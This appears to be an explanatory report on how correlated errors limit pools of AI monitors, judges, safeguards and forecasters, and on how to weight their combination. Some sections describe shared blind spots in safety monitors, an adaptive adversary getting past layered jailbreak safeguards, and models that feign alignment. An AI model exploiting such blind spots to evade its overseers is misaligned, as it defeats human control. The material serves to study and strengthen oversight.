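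### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers met the problem of shared failures long before language models. One proposal for making software reliable was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of inputs. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, so the two researchers rejected the assumption.

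Monitors, like other programs, can fail together without copying or influencing one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each of two monitors catches every easy attack but misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each monitor then misses 10% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks get past both monitors, which is 5% of all attacks, five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. The correlation between their errors is 0.44.

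### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

With three or more monitors, the correlation between each pair no longer determines the all-wrong rate. Consider three models that are each wrong half the time. Models A and B are independent, so both are wrong on 25% of questions. Model C can follow any of three patterns:

| Model C is wrong when | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|
| exactly one of A and B is wrong | 0% |
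| an independent coin lands heads | 12.5% |
| A and B are both wrong or both right | 25% |

In every row, each model is wrong half the time and every pair of models errs independently, so the three pools have identical error rates and pairwise correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this ambiguity exists for any pool of three or more models, so no formula based on pairwise correlations can recover how often all the models are wrong at once.

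The ambiguity is also large at realistic miss rates. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and each pair's misses have a correlation of 0.6, the share of attacks that all three miss can be anywhere from 2.8% to 6.4%.

How monitors share failures matters more in larger pools. In one pool, each monitor misses half of the hard attacks. In another, 4.7% of attacks lie in a blind spot that all the monitors share, and each monitor independently misses 5.6% of the remaining attacks. In both pools, every monitor misses 10% of attacks overall, and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.44.

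| Number of monitors | All-wrong rate with hard attacks | All-wrong rate with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.7% |

An extra monitor gives another chance to catch attacks that are merely hard to detect, but it adds no protection against attacks in a blind spot that all the monitors share. A developer can tell these cases apart only by running all the monitors on the same attacks and counting how often they all fail.

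### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They studied 71 models on Helm, run by Stanford, and 349 on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with more than 12,000 questions on each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% on Helm and 13% on Hugging Face.

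When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, for shared architecture and similar size. Someone who builds a pool from the best available models may therefore get more overlap in errors than someone who picks at random. Choosing models from different companies gives little assurance of separate errors either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

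Shared errors may rise with accuracy partly because of the questions. A strong model fails mainly on questions where a wrong option is unusually tempting or the answer key is mistaken, and in both cases other strong models would tend to choose the same option.

These percentages can't replace ρ in the joint-miss identity because they show how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Two yes-or-no monitors that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer, so they would agree 100% of the time by this measure even if their misses were independent. The results are evidence that models' errors have common causes, but they don't show how many attacks a pair of monitors would miss.

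Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how similar each pair's texts were by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns the texts shared. They compared the same models' wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, using a score that is 0 when agreement is at chance level. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar, so the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement. Differences in the meaning of the texts, measured alone, did not predict shared errors.

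### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

Studies of AI judges (models that grade or compare texts) measure joint errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 human annotators chose most often. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

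Kish's formula converts an average correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For n equally weighted judges with average correlation ρ, it gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with this correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Even when all ten agree, their agreement is no stronger evidence than agreement among about 3.5 independent judges.

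A version of the formula for unequal weights measures the combined effect of weight collapse and correlation. If S is the sum of the squared weights and ρ is the average correlation between the monitors' errors, the number of independent votes is 1 / (S + ρ(1 − S)). Three equally weighted monitors have 3 votes if their errors are independent and about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.39. With the same correlation and weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, they have about 1.04. Correlation therefore removes about 1.3 votes, and weight collapse removes about 0.65 more. The number of votes, like the average correlation used to calculate it, shows how much averaging reduces errors but not whether the monitors share a blind spot.

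Kohli also tested how much better weights could help. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges kept their actual error rates for easy and hard items but erred independently. Weighting judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable annotators, closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. When the panel was wrong, at least one judge was usually right, but the weights could not be used to identify which one.

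Some of the shared errors came from a bias toward answering "contradiction." It was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the pairs, but wrongly choosing it accounted for about half of the errors on pairs that all nine judges got wrong. No set of weights can correct a bias that every model shares. Human disagreement may explain other shared errors, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators were divided.

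### A floor under the error rate

How low could the error rate of a very large pool go? Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, answer this for yes-or-no questions under a simple assumption. Each question has a level of difficulty that affects all models, and each model adds independent noise. A model is wrong when the sum crosses a threshold. The share of the variation that comes from the common difficulty is ρ, here called the latent correlation. If each model has accuracy a, the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

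floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

as the pool grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 90% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 3.5%. On those questions the shared difficulty is so great that more than half of the models are wrong, and a larger pool only makes the wrong majority more stable.

This ρ is a latent correlation, while the ρ in the joint-miss identity is the correlation between the errors themselves. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.25.

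The floor applies when the pool has to choose between two equally likely answers. In monitoring, a developer can instead let any single monitor raise the alarm. Under the same assumption, the chance that every monitor misses an attack then keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. It would stop falling if there were some attacks that no monitor could catch, a possibility that a model based on smoothly varying difficulty leaves out.

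### All-wrong rates in large pools

Chen looked for such blind spots in 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading systems of mid-2026 to small open-weight models. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 wrong, or 5.2%. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because there were so few of these shared failures. The shared-difficulty model, fitted to the pairwise error rates, predicted 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval for that ratio of 1.7 to 3.4.

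The prediction depends heavily on using the latent correlation, which averaged 0.78. The ordinary correlation between the models' errors was 0.53. If Chen had used 0.53, the predicted all-wrong rate would have been 0.16% and the excess would have looked 32-fold. An earlier version of the analysis made this mistake.

There was no excess for pairs of models, but it grew steadily as Chen drew larger groups from the 67. This may explain why Turkmen and colleagues, who tested 12 models on medical questions, found that the shared-difficulty model reproduced the pattern of simultaneous errors well. Its predictions may be nearly right for a pool of three or four monitors.

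Other tasks gave very different all-wrong rates:

| Task | Questions | All models wrong | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | below 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

The last two rows come from the same benchmark. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of its questions, the all-wrong rate rose from practically zero to 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to be right by luck. Luck helps a monitor much less, even though its yes-or-no verdict is also a choice between fixed options. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% flags almost nothing that it doesn't recognise as dangerous, so it will rarely catch an unfamiliar attack by guessing.

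The MATH-500 figure is uncertain because some of the 17 failures may come from the grading or the test conditions. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3% on this benchmark for its R1 model in early 2025. An earlier automatic grader had also mis-scored models that gave long answers. The programming result provides separate support, because its grader ran each program on test cases, but it is based on only five events.

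The best single model was wrong on 16.4% of the MATH-500 problems, and every model was wrong on the same 5.2%. No method that selects one of the models' answers could get that 5.2% right, so relying on the best model gave up at most 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. Much of that gain may be unachievable in practice. On another set of questions, the routers Chen trained to choose one of 15 models for each question achieved at most 9% of the possible gain. This is less of a problem for monitors, because a developer can act on any alarm without first knowing which monitor is right.

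### Unanimous errors in radiology

In medicine, a wrong answer can look reliable when several models share it. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They built four groups of three models, took a majority vote in each, and counted "synchronized failures", in which all three models chose the same wrong option.

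Without reference material, synchronized failure occurred on 5.9% of questions on average. When the models received passages from a radiology reference site, the average was 6.5%. The highest rate came from a group of large models from three developers, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. The passages raised the accuracy of this group's vote from 85.5% to 87.0%, but they also raised its synchronized failure rate from 7.0% to 9.0%. The increase in synchronized failures was only four questions, so it may be due to chance. But all three models received the same passages, which are a possible common source of error. Monitors that share a search tool or a summary of an agent's actions would also have a possible common source of error.

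With the passages, the group's vote was wrong on 26 questions, and on 18 of them all three models agreed. A doctor who took unanimous agreement as reassurance would have had no warning about those 18. Confidence, which Wind and colleagues measured by how consistently a model repeated its answer, was not much of a warning either. Across all 34 models in the study, average confidence without reference material was 88% for answers that could seriously harm a patient and 95% for correct answers.

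The synchronized failure rate does not count questions on which all three models were wrong but chose different options, so the rate at which all three are wrong is at least as high. For a yes-or-no monitor the two rates are the same, because each question has only one wrong answer.

### Shared failures in layered safeguards

The questions in these studies were not designed to defeat the models. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead tested seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small and old open-weight model, against an automated adversary that adapted to each one. They also ran the adversary against the model with no safeguards. The safeguards included a guard model (a language model that classifies requests and replies), two linear probes and two text filters.

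The study measured how far the adversary succeeded with the same harmful requests against each safeguard, and correlated the results for each pair. For pairs without the guard model, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because no pair was distinguishable from two separate runs of the adversary against the unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Five of the 21 pairs were above that level, but by at most 0.026, and estimates of the level itself varied by 0.094.

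The safeguards are still not independent, partly because some harmful requests succeed easily against Vicuna-7B and others rarely do, whichever safeguard is in place. These differences in difficulty accounted for about 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard model. The experiment could not show that the rest came from how the safeguards work.

The correlations of around 0.6 also shouldn't be used in the joint-miss identity, because each safeguard faced inputs that the adversary had prepared for it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 inputs, the guard model blocked 786. Two others blocked none and left every reply unchanged, so the results of each correlated perfectly with those from using no safeguard. Two more blocked only 7 and 30.

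One safeguard therefore did nearly all the work. These are the adversary's success rates against different arrangements:

| Safeguards in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |
| Best of the other six, alone | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 57% |

Relying only on the guard model would have reduced protection by about one percentage point, a difference too small to establish with 300 attempts, so a rule that gave it nearly all the weight would have looked well justified. But against a second adversary with one-thirtieth of the search budget, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%, and weights learned from the first adversary would not have reflected this.

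Measuring safeguards separately also made the combination look stronger than it was. In separate tests, all six safeguards other than the guard model failed on 47% of requests, which predicted that an adversary would succeed 47% of the time against the six combined. The adversary actually succeeded 57% of the time. An all-wrong rate from a fixed set of attacks can likewise be too optimistic, because a real attacker can search for inputs that get past the whole pool.

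One benefit of overlap is that safeguards may raise the same false alarms, so fewer harmless requests are refused in total than if the false alarms were independent. When seven safeguards were each tested alone, 60% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones were refused under at least one of them, compared with the 81% expected if refusals were independent. But the combined system refused 83%, including many requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or how the model generates its reply, so they affect one another. Monitors that only read and score the same action would avoid that problem.

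### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Monitors are usually a second line of defence behind the training meant to make an AI system behave well. Dung and Mai examined whether different training methods and other alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques against seven possible failure modes, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a system that pretends to share its developers' goals early in training.

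Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor all fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all of their failure modes. Dung and Mai judge that all five failure modes of training on human ratings also apply to the other two techniques. For example, judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it, in which case neither people nor AI systems can give reliable ratings. Using all three techniques would then add little protection over using one.

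Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure modes. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by modifying its internal activity, shares only one clear failure mode with AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge: a model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. It can suggest which techniques are worth testing together, but it doesn't give a value for ρ.

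Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails alongside existing techniques. The same can hold for monitors. Suppose a developer has a monitor that misses 10% of attacks and can add one of two others. The first also misses 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the existing monitor's, so by the joint-miss identity the pair misses 6.4%. The second misses 30%, but independently of the existing monitor, so the pair misses only 3%. A rule that weights each monitor by its own record would favour the first.

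## What happens when AI forecasters are combined with equal, learned or concentrated weights?

A pool of forecasters, like a pool of monitors, gains most from members that make different mistakes. For the Brier score the gain has an exact size: a linear pool's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement. If p₁ to pₙ are the forecasts, w₁ to wₙ their weights, p the combined forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0), then

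(p − y)² = [w₁(p₁ − y)² + … + wₙ(pₙ − y)²] − [w₁(p₁ − p)² + … + wₙ(pₙ − p)²]

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a probability of 0.8, forecaster B gives it 0.4, and the event happens. With equal weights, the pool forecasts 0.6 and has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for A and 0.36 for B. If a second event also happens, and A gives it 0.4 and B gives it 0.8, each forecaster's error averages 0.20 over the two events, while the pool's still averages 0.16. The difference of 0.04 comes from the forecasters' disagreement, and equals the square of the 0.2 distance between each forecast and the pool's.

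With two forecasters, the disagreement is w(1 − w) times the squared difference between their forecasts, where w is A's weight. Equal weights maximize it at a quarter of the squared difference. Weights of 0.97 and 0.03 reduce it to about 3% of the squared difference, so weight collapse gives up nearly 90% of the benefit, but it moves the pool's score towards the better member's. An equal pool beats the better forecaster only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the two score 0.12 and 0.14, their forecasts must differ by more than about 0.2 on a typical question for the equal pool to do better.

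Krogh and Vedelsby published the identity in 1994. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues use it in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) to explain why some mixtures of language models forecast better than others. An exact identity of the same form holds for the log-odds pool under log loss. A linear pool's log loss is also never higher than its members' average, but the size of its gain, unlike the log-odds pool's, depends on the outcome.

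### Repeated runs of one forecaster

The simplest pool contains several runs of the same system. In the test by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0042, to 0.1140. That reduction equals, by the identity, the average variance among the ten forecasts, so a typical run differed from their average by about 0.065.

The gain from each added run shrinks quickly. If the runs are independent draws from the same system, averaging m of them removes a fraction 1 − 1/m of the error from run-to-run variation, so five runs remove 80% of it and ten remove 90%. This fits what Alur and colleagues saw on their larger set of 1,610 questions, where the score improved sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to 15. The median of ten runs (0.1138) and the average without the highest and lowest forecasts (0.1142) did about as well as the plain average.

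They also tried putting all the weight on one run per question. A language model read the ten forecasts with their reasoning and chose the one it judged best. This scored 0.1191, barely better than the 0.1199 for a single run in the same experiment. A model that could write its own forecast after reading the ten scored 0.1168, still worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues read the reasoning and found that these models gave too much attention to outlying opinions. Only the supervisor that could run new searches to settle disagreements beat the average, scoring 0.1125.

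Averaging can't remove a mistake that every run shares. All ten runs tend to give forecasts too close to 0.5, so their average is too close as well. When Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of the average by √3, a value they took from earlier theoretical work, the score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

They also tried learning the correction. It scored 0.1071 when fitted to the same benchmark, with each question left out in turn. It scored 0.1104, worse than the fixed value, when fitted to a different collection of questions. The learned correction helped only when it was fitted to questions similar to the ones it would be used on.

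### Five samples from five models

Aitchison and colleagues asked which models should supply a forecaster's samples when it is limited to five per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of dividing the five samples among these models with no more than three from any one model.

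The best division used two samples from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. Its effective number of models was 3.6.

The researchers measured each model's contribution by removing it and finding the best division of the samples among the remaining models. They scored forecasts with a rescaled log loss, where always forecasting 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, so one point is about 0.007 nats. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

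Tests with continuously varying weights gave similar results. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. The best weights for the three were 0.56 for the specially trained model, 0.26 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.18 for GPT-5.

Bayesian averaging would soon have given Grok 4 almost no weight because it was slightly less accurate, although it was the hardest model to replace. The five models' individual scores were within a few points of one another, but a lead of 3 points is about 0.021 nats per question. Over 113 questions, that adds up to 2.4 nats, or a weight ratio of about 10 to 1. After 500 questions with the same lead, the ratio would be above 30,000 to 1.

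The study is weak evidence for any exact division, though. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best division and scored it on the same 113 questions, which inflates its score. They regard the ranking of contributions as robust and the sizes as indicative, but they give no confidence intervals, so even the ranking is uncertain. If the difference between two teams' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, an average gap of 1.7 points would be only 1.2 standard errors.

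The limit of three samples per model also ruled out giving all five samples to one model, so only the tests with continuous weights compared mixtures with single models. The researchers used each model's average over three runs regardless of its share of the samples, which removes some of the noise that five actual samples would have. All four researchers work at Mantic, which builds AI forecasters.

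### Learned weights for pairs of weaker models

Learned weights did better than equal ones in a much larger comparison by Peng and colleagues, who tested whether two forecasters can together match a third that is better than either. They took 70 forecasters from the public benchmark ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered the same questions. Each group had at least 1,000 questions, counting the parts of compound questions separately. For each of the 1,121 pairs of weaker models in these groups, they fitted two coefficients to half of the questions and tested the combination on the other half.

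| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat both of their members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Equal log-odds pool | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Compared directly, the learned linear pool had a lower Brier score than the simple mean for 949 of the pairs, or 85%.

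Better weights are only part of the reason, because the learned coefficients don't have to sum to one and so also rescale the forecasts. In one group of seven older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a coefficient of 0.52, and Mistral Large, with 0.14. If both models gave an event a probability of 0.9, the pool gave it only about 0.60. This linear pool scored 0.148, compared with 0.177 for the group's strongest model and 0.170 for a learned log-odds pool of the same pair. The log-odds pool's coefficients pulled forecasts towards 0.5, while the linear pool's pulled them towards 0. The linear pool's better score therefore suggests that these models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

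The same pattern appears across the 16 groups. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues report the most notable gains, the best pair's coefficients sum to between 0.66 and 0.79. In six groups made up mostly of newer models, the best pair's coefficients sum to within 0.03 of one, so they act as ordinary weights.

To test whether recalibration alone could explain the results, Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched the group's strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so combining two models had a benefit beyond recalibration.

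The paper's headline result is that a learned linear pool of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of 16 groups, compared with 8 for the simple mean. Both counts use the pair in each group that turned out best on the test data, and the largest group has 136 eligible pairs, so one of them may succeed by luck. The 28.1% is more relevant to a developer who has to choose a pair in advance, although it also depends on hindsight, because the researchers used test scores to identify the strongest model.

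The data split probably also helps learned weights. Individual items were split at random, so parts of the same compound question could fall in both halves, and both halves covered the same period, whereas a developer has to learn weights from past questions and use them on later ones. Larger pools brought little further gain. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three models and returned to 11 with four or five.

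### A learned rule for fifteen models

Douven tested learned rules on 94 later questions from the prediction market Manifold. They all resolved after the 160 older questions he used for fitting and after every model's training data ended. The 15 models had no search tool, and they did badly. Their simple mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and their median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by always answering 0.5. A small neural network given all 15 forecasts scored 0.264, and the logistic regression scored 0.241.

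The best learned rule beat the mean by 0.072 but beat a constant 0.5 by only 0.009. Much of its advantage over the mean may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. A simple formula that Douven derived from the neural network supports this explanation. It subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and passes the result through the logistic function, so its forecasts always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. It scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression, though he had used about half of the test questions to find it.

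Nine of the regression's 15 coefficients were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Douven found that models with more independent errors tended to get larger coefficients, positive or negative (rank correlation 0.48). The size of a model's coefficient had almost no correlation with its accuracy. He concludes that the regression uses differences between models instead of picking out the best ones. But a regression on 15 similar forecasts and 160 questions can also produce large coefficients of opposite sign by chance, and the experiment doesn't show how much the coefficients would change with another training set.

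The regression did better than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lower average came from large improvements on some of them. The neural network did better than the mean on 62.

Giving all the weight to the model with the best record would have been risky here. Some of the older questions resolved before the models' training data ended, so the answers could have been in that data. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of 208 questions and ninth on the 94 later ones, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Douven notes that this also put the learned rules at a disadvantage, because they had to learn from the older questions.

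### Teams of bots against professionals

Metaculus runs live tournaments in which AI systems, called bots, forecast future events. To compare them with its professional forecasters, it forms a team from the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer. Metaculus gives each bot on the team equal weight when it combines their forecasts. It takes the median for yes-or-no questions, the median for each option, rescaled so that the options sum to one, for multiple-choice questions, and the average of the predicted distributions for numerical questions.

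On 99 questions in spring 2026, the bot team scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professionals (95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above). The top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them, and the results were too noisy to rank those team sizes. Teams of 30 or more bots were clearly worse.

The summer results were closer still, with the ten-bot team finishing 0.26 points per question behind the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to show that either side was better. In the second quarter of 2025 it was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar closing of the gap between AI models and elite human forecasters.

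A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored 12.08 points below the professionals. A few wild forecasts have little effect on a median, but a majority of weak ones can make it inaccurate. Equal weights worked well for Metaculus only after it had excluded most of the candidates based on their track records.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have tried for decades to set the weights within a team of forecasters by past performance, with disappointing results. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a 2004 comparison by Stock and Watson, in which combined forecasts did well against single models, but the best weights were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. The forecast combination puzzle is the finding that supposedly optimal weights often produce worse forecasts than equal ones.

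The usual explanation for why learned weights can do worse than equal weights is estimation error. Optimal weights depend on how large the forecasters' errors are and how correlated they are, and a short record gives only a rough estimate of both. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that estimated weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. Relations between forecasters can also change over time, so weights learned from past data may no longer be suitable.

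*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, argues that error in estimating the weights matters only if optimal weights offer little gain over equal ones. It cites work by Elliott, who calculated the largest possible gain and found that it is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a different account in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They show that tests comparing the accuracy of two combinations can have low power because of how researchers usually produce combined forecasts. A test may therefore fail to detect that a learned combination is better, and the researcher keeps equal weights by default. They find that more efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible. On this view, some of the published ties between learned and equal weights are failures to detect a difference.

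If estimation error is the cause, a developer with a short record should keep equal weights, but if the tests are weak, a tie does not prove that learning the weights is useless. Both causes can be present in the same dataset, since a short record makes the weights noisy and the test weak.

### How long a record do learned weights need?

The identity makes it possible to estimate when learning becomes worthwhile. With two forecasters, the pool's average Brier score depends on A's weight w as follows:

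score at w = lowest possible score + D(w − w*)²

Here w* is the best weight and D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. Equal weighting has a fixed error, the distance between w* and 0.5. The error of a learned weight is random, and its typical size shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the record's length. Learned weights become the better choice once their typical error is smaller than the fixed error of equal weighting.

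In Alur and colleagues' mixture of their system with market prices, for example, the learned weight on the system was 0.33, which is 0.17 below the equal weight of 0.5. Its 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 implies a standard error of about 0.09. The record of 1,610 questions was therefore long enough to make the standard error smaller than the distance from equal weighting. With about 440 questions, the two would have been about equal. The questions came from 322 markets at five dates each, so 440 questions correspond to about 90 markets.

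Even so, learning the weights helped only a little. The system scored 0.126, the market price 0.111 and the learned mixture 0.106. By the identity, an equal mixture would have scored about 0.107, so most of the improvement over the market price came from including the system, not from learning how much weight to give it. Concentrated weights would have lost that improvement. Hedge, run on the Brier score with a learning rate of 0.5, would have finished with about 200,000 times as much weight on the market price as on the system.

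On a smaller set of 76 questions, combining the system with the market price using learned weights did worse than using the system alone. The system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097. The system's learned weight was 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00, and the mixture scored 0.079 on questions left out of the fitting.

A rule of thumb extends the calculation to more models. In ordinary least-squares fitting, each freely estimated weight raises the expected squared error on new items by a fraction of about 1/n, where n is the number of independent items in the record. Learning therefore pays once n exceeds the number of free weights divided by the proportional improvement that the best weights offer over equal ones. If the weights must sum to one, a pool of N models has N − 1 free weights, which gives these break-even records:

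| Improvement available over equal weights | 2 models | 5 models | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 items | 40 items | 140 items |
| 3% | 33 items | 133 items | 467 items |
| 1% | 100 items | 400 items | 1,400 items |

For the mixture with market prices, the available improvement was about 1.2%. This gives a break-even record of roughly 80 markets, which is close to the estimate from the interval.

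These figures help explain the puzzle in economics. A forecaster of quarterly growth or inflation gets four outcomes a year, so collecting 400 items would take a century, and the economy would change in that time.

They also help explain why learned rules won in the studies by Peng and colleagues and by Douven. Those rules could correct large biases as well as adjust the weights, which made much larger improvements possible. Peng and colleagues fitted two coefficients to at least 500 items. Douven's regression had 16 coefficients, but its Brier score was 23% below the mean's. By the same rough calculation, an improvement of that size would need only 50 to 70 questions, and he had 160.

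The bottom row of the table is more realistic for a team of forecasters that are already well calibrated and similar in skill. Ten bots have nine free weights, so achieving an available improvement of 1% would require about 900 independent questions. The spring Metaculus tournament had 297 scored questions, so collecting 900 would take about three tournaments of that size, and many of the bots would be running on different models by the end. Methods that pull the learned weights towards equal ones need less data because they reduce the error in estimating the weights, though they add a small bias.

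## When is it right to let one model dominate?

One model should decide alone when no answer from the others would justify changing its own. This can happen if it is far more accurate than the rest, or if the rest mostly repeat its evidence with extra noise. Running the others then costs money, adds false alarms and lets weak models outvote a strong one. The regret guarantee of Bayesian averaging is also more useful in this case, because it measures performance against the best single model, which is the right benchmark here.

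### How many judges does it take to outvote the best one?

Suppose several judges answer yes or no, their errors are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of error cost the same. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to combine such votes in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). A judge with accuracy a should get a vote of weight

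ln(a / (1 − a))

This is the log-odds that the judge is right. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, because a vote from that judge multiplies the odds of its answer by a/(1 − a). When votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

The best judge should decide alone when its log-odds of being right exceed the sum of the others'. A judge with 95% accuracy has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and a judge with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. Two 80% judges who agree have combined odds of 16 to 1, so the 95% judge outweighs them. Three who agree have combined odds of 64 to 1, so they should overrule the 95% judge when it disagrees with them.

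A simple majority of the 95% judge and two 80% judges would be right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone. With a third 80% judge, the log-odds vote is right 96.8% of the time. The table gives the number of equally good weaker judges needed to overrule the best one:

| Accuracy of the best judge | Weaker judges at 60% | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
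| 95% | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 99% | 12 | 6 | 4 |

*Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* uses the term "expert rule" for letting the best judge decide alone, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for using it. With only two judges, the better one should always decide, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out. The other judge's vote could matter only when the two disagree, and then the better judge is more likely to be right.

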